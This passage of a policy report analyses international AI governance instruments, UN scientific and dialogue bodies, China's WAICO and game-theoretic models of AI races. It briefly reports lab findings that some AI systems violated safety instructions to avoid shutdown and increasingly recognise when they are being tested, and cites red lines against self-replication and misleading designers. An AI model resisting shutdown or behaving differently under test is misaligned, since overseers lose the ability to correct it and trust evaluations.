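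The choice of documents matters at least as much as the method. American and British issuers produced 34 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues read. Neither China nor any African or South American country was represented on its own, partly because they considered only texts in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. Hagendorff read only English documents and acknowledged the resulting bias towards Western ones. Tidjon and Khomh found 521 keywords, of which 167 came from the United States and 27 from China. Corrêa and colleagues searched for texts from Latin America and Africa, but Nanowerk reports that most of their guidelines still came from Western Europe, North America and Asia. Faveri and Bhasin left out eleven strategies that were not in English.

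This skew can lead reviewers to think that an idea missing from their sample is missing from AI ethics worldwide. A 2019 document from the think tank Research ICT Africa, which Tidjon and Khomh included, urged governments to define African values for AI and to protect collective as well as individual privacy when data crosses borders. A reviewer who read only documents from rich countries might conclude that nobody had considered collective privacy. African governments have since written much more. Faveri and Bhasin examined three regions and found that national strategies followed the regional one most closely in the African Union.

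It is also risky to treat the most common principles as the most important. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* quotes Fjeld and colleagues as saying that people often asked them why the environment was not more prominent in their results. They answered that too few documents discussed it to make it a theme. That described the documents fairly, but if drafters use the list of themes to decide what matters, they will leave out subjects just because earlier documents rarely discussed them.

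### Six texts and eight hard questions

A better method is therefore to list difficult matters and look for each one in the agreements. The tables below do this for six of the main instruments and eight matters that bear on advanced AI. "Addressed" means that the text states what somebody should do about the matter or backs a scheme for it. "Mentioned" means that the text touches on the matter or covers only part of it. General references to the "life cycle" of AI do not count, since every system has one. The grades are an original reading of the wording and are not taken from the studies above. Other readers could reasonably move several of them by a step, so the tables quote a few words wherever a grade is open to argument.

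The first four matters concern how companies develop advanced AI and whether anyone can stop it.

| Instrument | Loss of human control | Conditions for halting development | Use inside the company before release | AI doing AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Addressed: people can have systems "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely" | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| UNESCO | Mentioned: only humans may decide to "cede control in limited contexts" | Absent | Absent | Absent |
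| Hiroshima | Mentioned: lists "self-replicating" models as a risk | Mentioned: no systems that pose "substantial risks to safety" | Absent | Mentioned: lists models "training other models" as a risk |
| Seoul | Absent: each company chooses which risks to cover | Addressed: "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if risks stay too high | Mentioned: protects "unreleased model weights" from theft | Absent |
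| Council of Europe | Mentioned: "oversight requirements" | Mentioned: parties consider a "moratorium or ban" on certain uses | Mentioned, mainly to exclude it | Absent |
| New Delhi | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The other four concern relations between countries and the distribution of power and benefits.

| Instrument | Cross-border incident reports | Military use | Concentration of power | Sharing of benefits |
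|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Absent | Absent | Mentioned: rules should encourage "competition" | Mentioned: benefits "broadly and fairly shared" |
| UNESCO | Absent | Mentioned: machines should not take "life and death decisions" | Addressed: prevent "abuse of dominant market positions" | Addressed: advanced countries have a "responsibility of solidarity" |
| Hiroshima | Mentioned: "reporting of incidents", but not specifically across borders | Absent | Absent | Mentioned: AI for "the world's greatest challenges" |
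| Seoul | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned: AI for "the world's greatest challenges" |
| Council of Europe | Mentioned: parties "exchange relevant and useful information" | Mentioned, only to exclude it | Mentioned: protects the "separation of powers" | Absent |
| New Delhi | Absent | Absent | Mentioned: "Democratic Diffusion of AI" | Addressed: "affordability of and access to AI resources" |

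Of the 48 entries, 25 are "absent" and five are "addressed". No text addresses the use of models inside companies before release, AI doing AI research, cross-border incident reporting or military use. Some of the absences are reasonable, since sixteen companies shouldn't be expected to write rules for military use. But cross-border incident reporting is relevant to the purpose of nearly all these texts, because an incident in one country can show others that a system is less safe than they had thought.

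One grade is generous, because the New Delhi Declaration, published in full by NewsX (2026), recognises the importance of affordable access to AI, but its endorsers only "take note" of a voluntary charter for spreading it. Other grades may look harsh. The Seoul companies promised to assess risks before and during training, which arguably covers whatever a company does with a model before release. But assessing a model during training is different from deciding which of the company's own systems the model may operate once it works. A company could carry out every assessment in the Seoul text and still give an unreleased model access to its internal network.

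The Seoul text is also the only one that addresses halting development, and companies, not governments, made those promises. It is unusual for the parties a clause would restrict to write the strictest version of it. The companies probably did so because they kept control of the thresholds, and therefore of how likely they were ever to have to halt. The text provides for sharing sensitive details with trusted parties such as a company's "home government", which for most of the signatories would leave the rest of the world uninformed.

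### The countries outside

An agreement can cover every difficult matter and still fail because important countries have not joined. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, contains the best-known measure of participation. It covers seven recent initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles, the Bletchley Declaration and the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention. Only the G7 members were parties to all seven, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were parties to none.

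By 2024, 75 of the UN's 193 members had joined at least one of the seven initiatives, and 118 had joined none. The New Delhi Declaration has since reduced that second number, though the totals don't show exactly by how much. Eighty-nine countries have endorsed the declaration. If all of them are UN members, at least 14 came from the group of 118. The real number is probably higher, since it would be 14 only if all of the other 75 had endorsed the declaration too. On the same assumption, 104 UN members have not endorsed it.

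The figure of 118 also makes the gap look larger than it was. The advisory body left out the UN's own texts, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which all of UNESCO's members adopted in 2021. Several of the seven initiatives overlap, too. The G20's principles, for example, repeat the OECD's, so a G20 member could count as a party to two initiatives for accepting the same principles.

How much these absences matter depends on what an agreement is for. A rule about training the most capable models needs only the few countries where companies do that training. For a rule about sharing benefits or reporting incidents, the absence of a country like Malawi is a serious problem, because it would receive both the benefits and the reports. The New Delhi endorsers included dozens of poorer states as well as the United States, China and Russia, which is about as broad as participation gets,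 but those three countries gave up almost nothing by endorsing.

The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* divides an international regime into seven building blocks: red lines, safety standards, technical cooperation, emergency response, benefit sharing, institutions, and compliance mechanisms. The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI and organised the Asilomar principles, checked existing initiatives against each block and found none that covered emergency response or compliance.

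Both results need some qualification. The tracker seems to predate the incident channel that the United States and China agreed in September 2026, since it lists the UN's scientific panel on AI as "forthcoming". That channel is a small start on emergency response. The institute's bar for compliance is high because it is looking for verification and enforcement. By a looser standard, the Council of Europe's convention would count, because it will require parties to report on what they have done. The institute also wants governments to build the regime it describes, so it has some interest in finding little already in place. Its conclusion on compliance still agrees with the tables above, in which the strictest promise depends on each company's assessment of its own model.

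### Whether silence is the price of agreement

Diplomats often defend omissions as necessary for agreement. They argue that no one would sign a text that dealt with everything, so drafters leave out whatever would drive an essential party away. One can test this by asking whether a party that accepted the text would have refused it if it had covered the omitted issue.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI excludes "matters relating to national defence" from its scope. The organisation's founding statute of 1949 contains almost the same sentence about the Council of Europe as a whole. The convention's drafters therefore had no mandate to write rules for armies, and the exclusion was not a concession to get governments to accept binding rules on AI. If governments left out defence to reach an agreement, they did so in 1949, when the founders included neutral Ireland and Sweden alongside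 members of NATO.

A separate clause of the convention is better evidence for the claim. A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, provided they respect international law. The statute did not require this exemption. It matters more in daily life than the exclusion of defence, because it can cover an intelligence service that uses AI to watch a country's own residents. The option to deal with private companies by "other measures" also looks like a concession. According to press reports at the time, the United States pressed for something like it during the talks.

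It is less clear what these concessions achieved. The drafters weakened the treaty to get the United States to sign, but it has not ratified the treaty and may never be legally bound by it. China never took part. The US signature may still have some value, and the treaty might otherwise have had fewer parties, but the same reasoning would justify almost any concession.

UNESCO's recommendation is the strongest evidence against the claim that drafters reach consensus by leaving subjects out. It covers monopolies, solidarity with poorer countries, social scoring and machines that make life-and-death decisions, and no member blocked it. One explanation is that it isn't binding, so governments could accept a long list of subjects and ignore it afterwards. If so, drafters can win a party's acceptance either by omitting subjects or by weakening the text's legal force.

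The New Delhi Declaration does not fit that explanation, because it has neither coverage nor force. The United States also seems to have cared what voluntary texts said, since it refused the Paris statement and then endorsed a declaration without the word "governance" in it. If a government can safely ignore such a text, it should not matter to that government whether the text mentions human control. The United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2021 and could not object there, so its absence may explain the breadth of UNESCO's text as much as the text's weakness does.

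Drafters may have to leave a subject out to get the agreement of a particular party that objects to it being on the international agenda at all. But the need for agreement is a bad general excuse for omissions, because drafters can use it for any of them, including ones that nobody asked for.

### Why drafters leave things out

The Asilomar principles and the Hiroshima code make it harder to excuse some omissions as failures of foresight. Researchers called for controls on self-improving AI in the Asilomar principles in 2017, two years before the OECD adopted its own principles. Few officials would have taken the danger seriously then, and Hagendorff still treated AGI as speculation in 2020. But in the 2023 Hiroshima code, the G7 governments listed models "training other models" among the risks developers should watch. Some of the same governments endorsed the New Delhi text in 2026, even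 though it omits this risk.

The omission of models that companies use before release is more likely to be a real failure of foresight. The Council of Europe's convention does not apply to research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This was a sensible way to protect research when an unreleased system sat on a laboratory's computer until the company sold it. A company can now have an unreleased system work on the company's own software, with access to its networks, for months before any customer sees it. The exception for risky testing might cover this, but the drafters had experiments in mind rather than systems doing employees' work. Review dates would help with omissions of this kind, since the parties would only need to update their view of how the technology works.

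One sign of disagreement is a passage that appears in one text but not the next, such as the Paris language on market concentration, which is absent from the New Delhi text. Another is a party that accepts a general text but refuses a more detailed one, as China did with the military documents of 2023 and 2024. Better drafting will not fill gaps caused by disagreement, because the objecting party already understands the proposal. It will accept the missing words only if something else changes, such as what it gets in return or what it expects its rivals to do.

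Other matters are missing because the people they affect were not there to raise them. The early guidelines were written mostly by companies and researchers in rich countries, so no government needed to oppose a passage on data labellers' wages to keep it out. If this explanation is right, a matter should appear more often when the people it affects are present. The tables give this some support. The sharing of benefits is addressed only in the texts from UNESCO, where poorer countries are a majority, and New Delhi, where India was the host. The texts from the OECD, the G7 and the companies mention it at most.

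Six texts are too few to prove this, and the purpose of each body may explain the pattern just as well. Taking part is also not enough for countries to get all their concerns into a text. Many poorer countries took part at New Delhi, but the declaration does not address market concentration or mention inequality. It does cover the subject they cared about most, but without requiring rich countries to give anything up.

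Cross-border incident reports are the hardest omission to classify, because all these causes could apply. In 2019 drafters had few international AI incidents to learn from. Companies do not like to publicise their failures, and a government may not want rivals to learn how capable its country's systems are. After the cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the affected countries' governments depended on an American company to tell them what its model had done. The channel between Washington and Beijing will not change that for other countries, since the two governments can tell each other about an incident without telling the country where it happened.

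## How common principles are negotiated, and by whom

Governments have arrived at common principles on AI by three main routes. In the first, scientists try to agree on the facts and leave governments to decide what to do about them. In the second, all countries meet in one forum and look for common ground. In the third, a small group of like-minded governments writes a text and invites others to adopt it later. Each route puts different people in charge of the drafting, which affects what the text contains and which governments will accept it.

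### Shared evidence

The International AI Safety Report is the scientific report that governments backed at the Bletchley summit. According to Bengio's *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, its panel includes experts from thirty countries, the EU and the UN, and the report is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research.

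The two bodies differ in who approves the final text. In the IPCC, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, so a government that accepts the summary has accepted every sentence in it. National experts advise on the AI report, but its chair, Bengio, makes the final decisions, under the terms set out in the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), from Britain's technology ministry, DSIT. He can therefore keep a finding that a government dislikes. But a government does not endorse the report by nominating an expert, so it can later ignore the findings without contradicting itself.

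The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. TIME reported that about thirty countries and international organisations backed it, including Britain, China and the EU. The United States had backed the first edition but declined to back this one. Backing the report carried no obligations, so the burden of compliance cannot explain the refusal. More likely, the administration objected to having an international report at all, or did not want to endorse a document about AI's dangers.

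The UN has since created its own scientific body. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), the idea came from the advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres set up in October 2023. In September 2024 the advisers recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, and member states promised both in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. The General Assembly created both by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States chose not to object to the AI panel, although at the same meeting it demanded a vote on an unrelated resolution and cast the only vote against it.

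The United States changed its position within six months. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Guterres recommended 40 of more than 2,600 candidates for the panel. On 12 February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

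This vote is a poor measure of what governments think of the panel. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no position, and a small mission may miss a vote just because it has nobody free. Ukraine supported the panel but had serious reservations about the Russian member, whom its delegate accused of close links to Russian state institutions. In the debate, only the United States objected to the panel's existence.

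The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and come from 37 countries. Eight are from Africa, while the United States, China and Germany have two each. Americans and Chinese make up a tenth of the panel, although their countries have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the panel's figures. This wide spread of nationalities seems right for a body whose reports every government is supposed to trust, but it would be a handicap if the panel needed inside knowledge of how the leading companies work.

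The panel released its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. It found that AI capabilities are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them, citing a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. It also found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. In laboratory tests, some systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them.

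The panel also found that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but adoption in the global South lags far behind. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so they depend on systems they cannot build or inspect. The panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to act but may get it too late to use it.

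The panel recommends no policies, because the Assembly asked it to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. Military AI is outside its mandate. The members describe the report as a "broad consensus" and do not expect each other to endorse every point. In February, Britain's delegate had foreseen such disagreements and urged the members to agree on a procedure for managing them and to publish it.

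The panel's funding is another possible source of distrust. Fudan University lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network, an American philanthropy. The university welcomes their support but asks donors to share capacity and ownership as well as bring their own agendas.

Two other efforts have brought scientists together without a UN mandate. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in 2023, when Bengio and three other computer scientists, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened Western and Chinese colleagues in England. At their next meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The other four were that no system should seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry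 out serious cyberattacks, or mislead its designers about its potential to cross the other red lines.

The Singapore Consensus came out of a conference that Singapore's government hosted in April 2025. More than 100 researchers took part, including some from American and Chinese institutions. They agreed on a list of research problems, such as how to assess the risks of AI systems, build trustworthy ones, and monitor and stop them after release. They argued that even rivals have reason to share some of this research, just as competing aircraft manufacturers share safety information. Agreement was probably easier because a list of questions does not oblige anyone to accept a particular answer.

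These four efforts reached the same conclusion, but not independently. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, co-founded the Dialogues and helped plan the Singapore conference. Researchers who attend a meeting on the dangers of AI are also more likely than their colleagues to think AI is dangerous. The UN panel is the best check on this, because Guterres wanted experts from every region and many disciplines, and they still reported that methods for controlling AI are lacking.

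### Whether scientists have moved governments

A few official texts contain wording close to the scientists'. In May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a statement in Seoul that listed "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission" among the severe risks of AI. This closely resembles the Beijing red line but does not prove influence, because organisations that test AI models were already using the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" and the ministers could have got it from them. The ministers also described a risk, whereas the scientists had proposed a prohibition. China, whose scientists had helped to write the red line, was not one of the 27 countries.

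There is better evidence that legislators have used the International AI Safety Report. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July discussion among specialists. Participants said that the report's division of risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appears in Chinese AI law. They also discussed SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, whose public reporting rules draw partly on the same report. The participants spoke anonymously and in general terms, so the Chinese example deserves some caution.

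In each case, governments adopted the scientists' description of the danger much more readily than the remedies they proposed. The shared description is still useful, because two governments that classify risks in the same way can compare incidents, and a company can write one assessment for both. But governments concede nothing by adopting a classification, and doing so does not show that they regard the risks as urgent. Participants in the July discussion disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of AGI.

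The American position also shows a limit of shared evidence. The United States has more AI researchers and better access to the leading companies than almost any other country, so ignorance of the science is unlikely to explain its refusal to back the reports. Evidence is much more likely to persuade a government that is unsure how dangerous AI is than one that objects to international bodies having any role.

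### A forum for every country

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The co-chairs spent six months consulting beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack the computers, skills and institutions to use AI well. Most other groups ranked safety first.

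The Dialogue drew delegations from 163 of the 193 UN members, more than 60 ministers, and over 1,000 companies, civil society groups and other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Tanner and colleagues, however, describe it as a meeting of all 193 members. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty, but nobody more senior.

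What came out was a summary by the co-chairs, which means that no delegation had to accept a word of it. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Countries remain divided in computing power, data, skills and institutions, and closing these divides requires investment and the sharing of knowledge and technology.
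- Developers and governments must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and must protect children in particular.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring everyone together.

The agenda also had four themes: opportunities, divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and human oversight. Opportunities, divides and human rights each became an area of convergence. Safe and trustworthy AI did not, even though most groups outside government had ranked safety first. The co-chairs instead found convergence on the UN's own role. Delegates certainly discussed safety, but the co-chairs may have thought governments were too far apart on it to claim convergence.

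The four areas also omit several harder questions. They do not include red lines, although IISD, a Canadian research institute, reported that Guterres had told the meeting his priorities were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. They call for investment without specifying who should pay, and they do not cover what people should do if a system escapes their control.

Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a meeting of civil society groups, companies and academics straight after the Dialogue in Geneva. Participants wanted concrete commitments, which might include red lines and a principle that AI must be controllable. They also asked for more openness about how the co-chairs had shaped the agenda, and for poorer countries to have more than a symbolic part in it.

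Costa Rica made the most practical proposal, "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) explains that this would mean shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation and incident reports that different countries' systems can read. It would make cross-border incident reporting easier, but not mandatory.

The second session is due in New York in May 2027, together with a review of the Global Digital Compact, and the panel should have its first full report ready by then. The Dialogue's mandate covers only that one further session, while the panel's members serve until February 2029, so they may outlast the forum where they are supposed to present their findings. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, and Chatham House points out that his successor could neglect the Dialogue, though not abolish it alone.

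### Small groups that others join

The OECD's AI principles spread well beyond the governments that wrote them. In 2018 the organisation convened more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. They produced a proposal in early 2019, which a committee of government officials turned into a draft recommendation. Ministers adopted it that May, and several countries outside the OECD joined at once. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, put the five principles for trustworthy AI into its own statement almost unchanged, so China accepted wording that it had no vote on.

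The OECD's definition of an AI system has spread even further. Members revised it in November 2023, and the Council of Europe's convention uses it nearly word for word. The EU's AI Act makes a very similar definition binding law. A definition is among the less contentious parts of any agreement, but it determines which systems the other rules apply to.

The G7 worked faster. Its leaders launched the Hiroshima process in May 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had brought AI to the attention of heads of government. The OECD surveyed members about the risks and opportunities, officials negotiated under Japan's chairmanship, and the leaders issued the guiding principles and code of conduct on 30 October. At the time, the EU was negotiating a binding AI Act, while Japan and the United States preferred voluntary rules. The negotiators avoided that dispute by asking developers to follow the code voluntarily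 and letting each jurisdiction implement it in its own way.

Japan then launched a Friends Group in May 2024, in which 49 countries and regions endorsed the aims of the process without renegotiating the text. Like China in the G20, members could either accept what others had written or stay out.

A group's founders may lose interest even as it gains members. G7 ministers updated the framework for company reports under the Hiroshima process in May 2026. But the nine declarations that G7 leaders adopted in Évian the following month did not mention the process, according to Tanner and colleagues. A different country chairs the G7 each year, and no treaty or permanent secretariat obliges each new chair to continue what Japan started.

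### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also started with a limited group, although it invites every country to join. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. Guterres attended the ceremony. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO's aims as international cooperation and global governance, to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

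More countries, including Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said the organisation had 38 founding members and that China, the first to ratify, was still working to set it up, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

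Russia's government has accepted the agreement too, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. At the start of December, it was less clear whether the agreement was in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* dates its entry into force to 26 November, but gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it, so Klerk.ru may have confused the two.

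The specialists cited by Tanner and colleagues thought that WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments, and noted that it had no Western members and few African ones. They were right in substance about the West, since no G7 or EU country was among the first 29 signatories, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. The claim about Africa seems wrong, because Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) counts ten African countries among the 29, about a third.

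WAICO has hardly begun to work, so it is too early to judge the complaint about commitments. Some of the same specialists observed that China has so far helped poorer countries more by releasing models that anyone can download than by making diplomatic promises. WAICO would matter more if it paid for computing power or training that its members could not otherwise afford.

### Breadth against depth

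The usual argument for small groups is that they can agree on more, and arithmetic supports it. Suppose each government has a 5% chance of objecting to a given clause, and a single objection removes it. The clause would survive about 70% of the time with seven governments (0.95⁷), but only about once in 20,000 attempts with 193 (0.95¹⁹³).

This calculation exaggerates the difficulty, because governments at the UN mostly negotiate in blocs. If ten blocs each had the same 5% chance of objecting, the clause would survive about 60% of the time. Governments can also trade one clause for another, or accept a clause because it isn't binding, as UNESCO's members may have done. But bargaining in blocs hides some disagreements, because a bloc may drop a small country's objection before the main negotiation starts.

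Universal forums are supposed to make up for this with greater authority. The Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that usually speaks jointly with China, argues for them on grounds of fairness. Its representative told the General Assembly in 2025 that developing countries needed full inclusion "in shaping the future of AI governance". Adopting the OECD's principles or joining the Friends Group would not meet that demand, because the members of those bodies finished the text before inviting anyone else.

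The United States disputes that the UN has this authority. Before the vote on the panel, the US delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Eight days later, in New Delhi, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI.

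The American argument is weak on security and regulation. People can use AI for cyberattacks and weapons, so it has a good deal to do with peace and security, and the panel can hardly regulate anything when it cannot even recommend a policy. If the United States wants the UN to work on security, it should object instead that the panel is not allowed to study military AI. Its case that it has little to gain from universality is stronger, because a country that leads in AI and has one vote in 193 can expect other members to ask it for access, money or restraint.

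The American delegate and the Group of 77 both appealed to sovereignty. For the United States, it meant that the UN should not constrain what Americans build. The Group of 77 mentioned it alongside equity in demanding a say over a technology that a few foreign companies control. A text that affirms "national sovereignty", as the New Delhi Declaration does, can therefore satisfy both without narrowing their disagreement.

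Some disputes of this kind come from misunderstanding rather than conflicting aims. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2020) examines relations between Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other. It argues that people usually underestimate how much mistrust comes from misunderstanding rather than fundamental disagreement. One of its examples is China's social credit system, which Western commentators often described as more unified and more dependent on AI than it was. The paper recommends translating important documents, exchanging researchers and finding practical matters on which people with different values can agree.

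Such misunderstandings arise easily in translation. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official's call for AI *anquan* could refer to a model escaping control, the theft of a model or a threat to the state. Costa Rica's proposal for shared terms would help reduce this ambiguity.

But the argument explains much less about the disputes at the UN. The United States and the Group of 77 understand each other's positions on the panel fairly well, and better translation would not reconcile them. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also wrote in 2020, when the most capable systems could barely hold a conversation. Governments now have far more to lose by trusting a rival, so disagreements about interests have probably become more important relative to misunderstandings about values.

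Theory also offers a case for starting with a small group and expanding it. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) models how the order in which states join an agreement affects its depth. In the model, states can often achieve deeper cooperation if the keenest begin alone and admit others over time than if everyone negotiates at the start. The founders set a high standard, which later entrants must accept to join.

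Starting with a group of founding countries works best if they benefit from cooperating even when no one else joins, as the OECD's members did when they agreed on a definition. It works badly for a limit on training advanced AI, because the founders would hold themselves back while a country outside the group kept training. The G7 lacks China, and the UN bodies lack real American support, so neither is a promising place to start such a limit.

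### Whether several forums are better than one

Given these gaps, some analysts would rather connect the existing forums than choose between them. Chatham House supports a "Dialogue of Dialogues", an idea from the Geneva meeting under which the UN would link separate initiatives without becoming a regulator. Small coalitions could write standards, for example on detecting faked videos, which other countries could then adopt. One specialist in the July discussion compared the UN's most plausible role to an orchestra conductor's.

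Having several forums has advantages. One can continue if another stalls, and governments can compare approaches before they commit to any. The OECD principles also reached China through the G20, a route that would not have existed with a single forum.

The disadvantage of having several forums is that a government can choose the least demanding one. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. The United States could easily sign this while rejecting the UN's work. Duplication is also harder on poorer countries, since a ministry with two AI specialists cannot send them to every meeting.

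Some of the specialists in July feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would divide the world into two camps. Chatham House also thinks the UN cannot compete with the two groupings. But Kazakhstan signed WAICO's founding agreement three weeks after it joined Pax Silica, so at least one government saw no need to choose. In November, China's ambassador in Washington also invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

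Countries outside the rivalry can gain a good deal from these arrangements, including common terms, cheaper compliance and perhaps some computing power. But Chatham House concedes that a Dialogue of Dialogues cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China. In July, the specialists expected little of substance from the September General Assembly unless the two powers cooperated on specific issues. Washington and Beijing did agree in September on a channel for AI incidents, but they negotiated it with each other, outside the UN, the G7 and WAICO.

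## Why parties that prefer restraint may still race

The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 does not require either government to slow down. Even if both governments wanted an agreement to slow down, it would be much harder to reach, because each would have to give something up while relying on the other to do the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's choices, can show when two parties that both prefer restraint will race anyway.

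### One race, three games

Suppose two countries are each trying to develop a very powerful AI system, and the benefits of having it are worth 1 in total. If both hold back until they know how to control the system, each gets 0.5. If one country races alone, it gets the whole benefit and the other gets nothing, but there is a 15% risk of a catastrophe that does harm C to each country. If both race, each can expect half the benefit, but the risk rises to 25%. If C = 4, the catastrophe would be four times as bad for a country as the whole benefit would be good.

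If the other country holds back, a country gets 0.5 by holding back too and 1 − 0.15C by racing, so racing is better when C is below 3.33. If the other country races, a country gets 0.5 − 0.25C by racing too and −0.15C by holding back, so racing is better when C is below 5. The table shows the results for three values of C.

| | C = 2 | C = 4 | C = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
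| One races alone | 0.7 for the racer, −0.3 for the other | 0.4 for the racer, −0.6 for the other | 0.1 for the racer, −0.9 for the other |
| Both race | 0 each | −0.5 each | −1 each |

When C is below 3.33, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if both had held back. This situation is called a **prisoner's dilemma**. Promises don't solve it, because each country would do better by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

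Each country is tempted to **free-ride**, or enjoy the safety that others' restraint produces without making the same sacrifice. A country that races while the other holds back faces a risk of 15% instead of 25%, and it also gets the whole benefit.

When C is between 3.33 and 5, each country does best by copying the other. This is an **assurance game**: both parties prefer joint restraint, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to. At C = 4, a country that is sure the other will hold back gets 0.5 by doing the same and 0.4 by racing, so it has no reason to race. If it expects the other to race, it will race too, because racing gets it −0.5 and holding back gets it −0.6. When it is unsure, it should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. At C = 3.5 it would need to be about 86% sure of the other's restraint, and at C = 4.5 only about 22%.

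When C is above 5, restraint is always better, and a country would hold back even while it watched the other race.

So when two governments disagree about C, they also disagree about which game they are playing. Suppose one believes C is 2 and the other believes it is 4. The second would hold back if it were confident that the first would too, but the first would race against even the most trustworthy rival, so both race. Inspections alone would not help, though they might if both governments believed C was 4. Either the first government would have to change its mind about the danger, or someone would have to add payments or penalties.

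Two governments can also agree on how bad a catastrophe would be and still disagree about C, because C is measured relative to the prize. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world will put C lower than one that expects the winner to gain a few years' export advantage. Estimates of the risk matter too. If a government thinks the risks are 3% and 5% instead of 15% and 25%, racing is its better reply in every case until C reaches 16.7.

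Many people who want their country to race see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs this view with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a joint race and 0 for holding back alone. The paper rejects the view, mainly on the grounds that it understates the risks of racing and overstates what the winner gets.

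### Why knowing more can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute released it as a report in 2013, and the peer-reviewed journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

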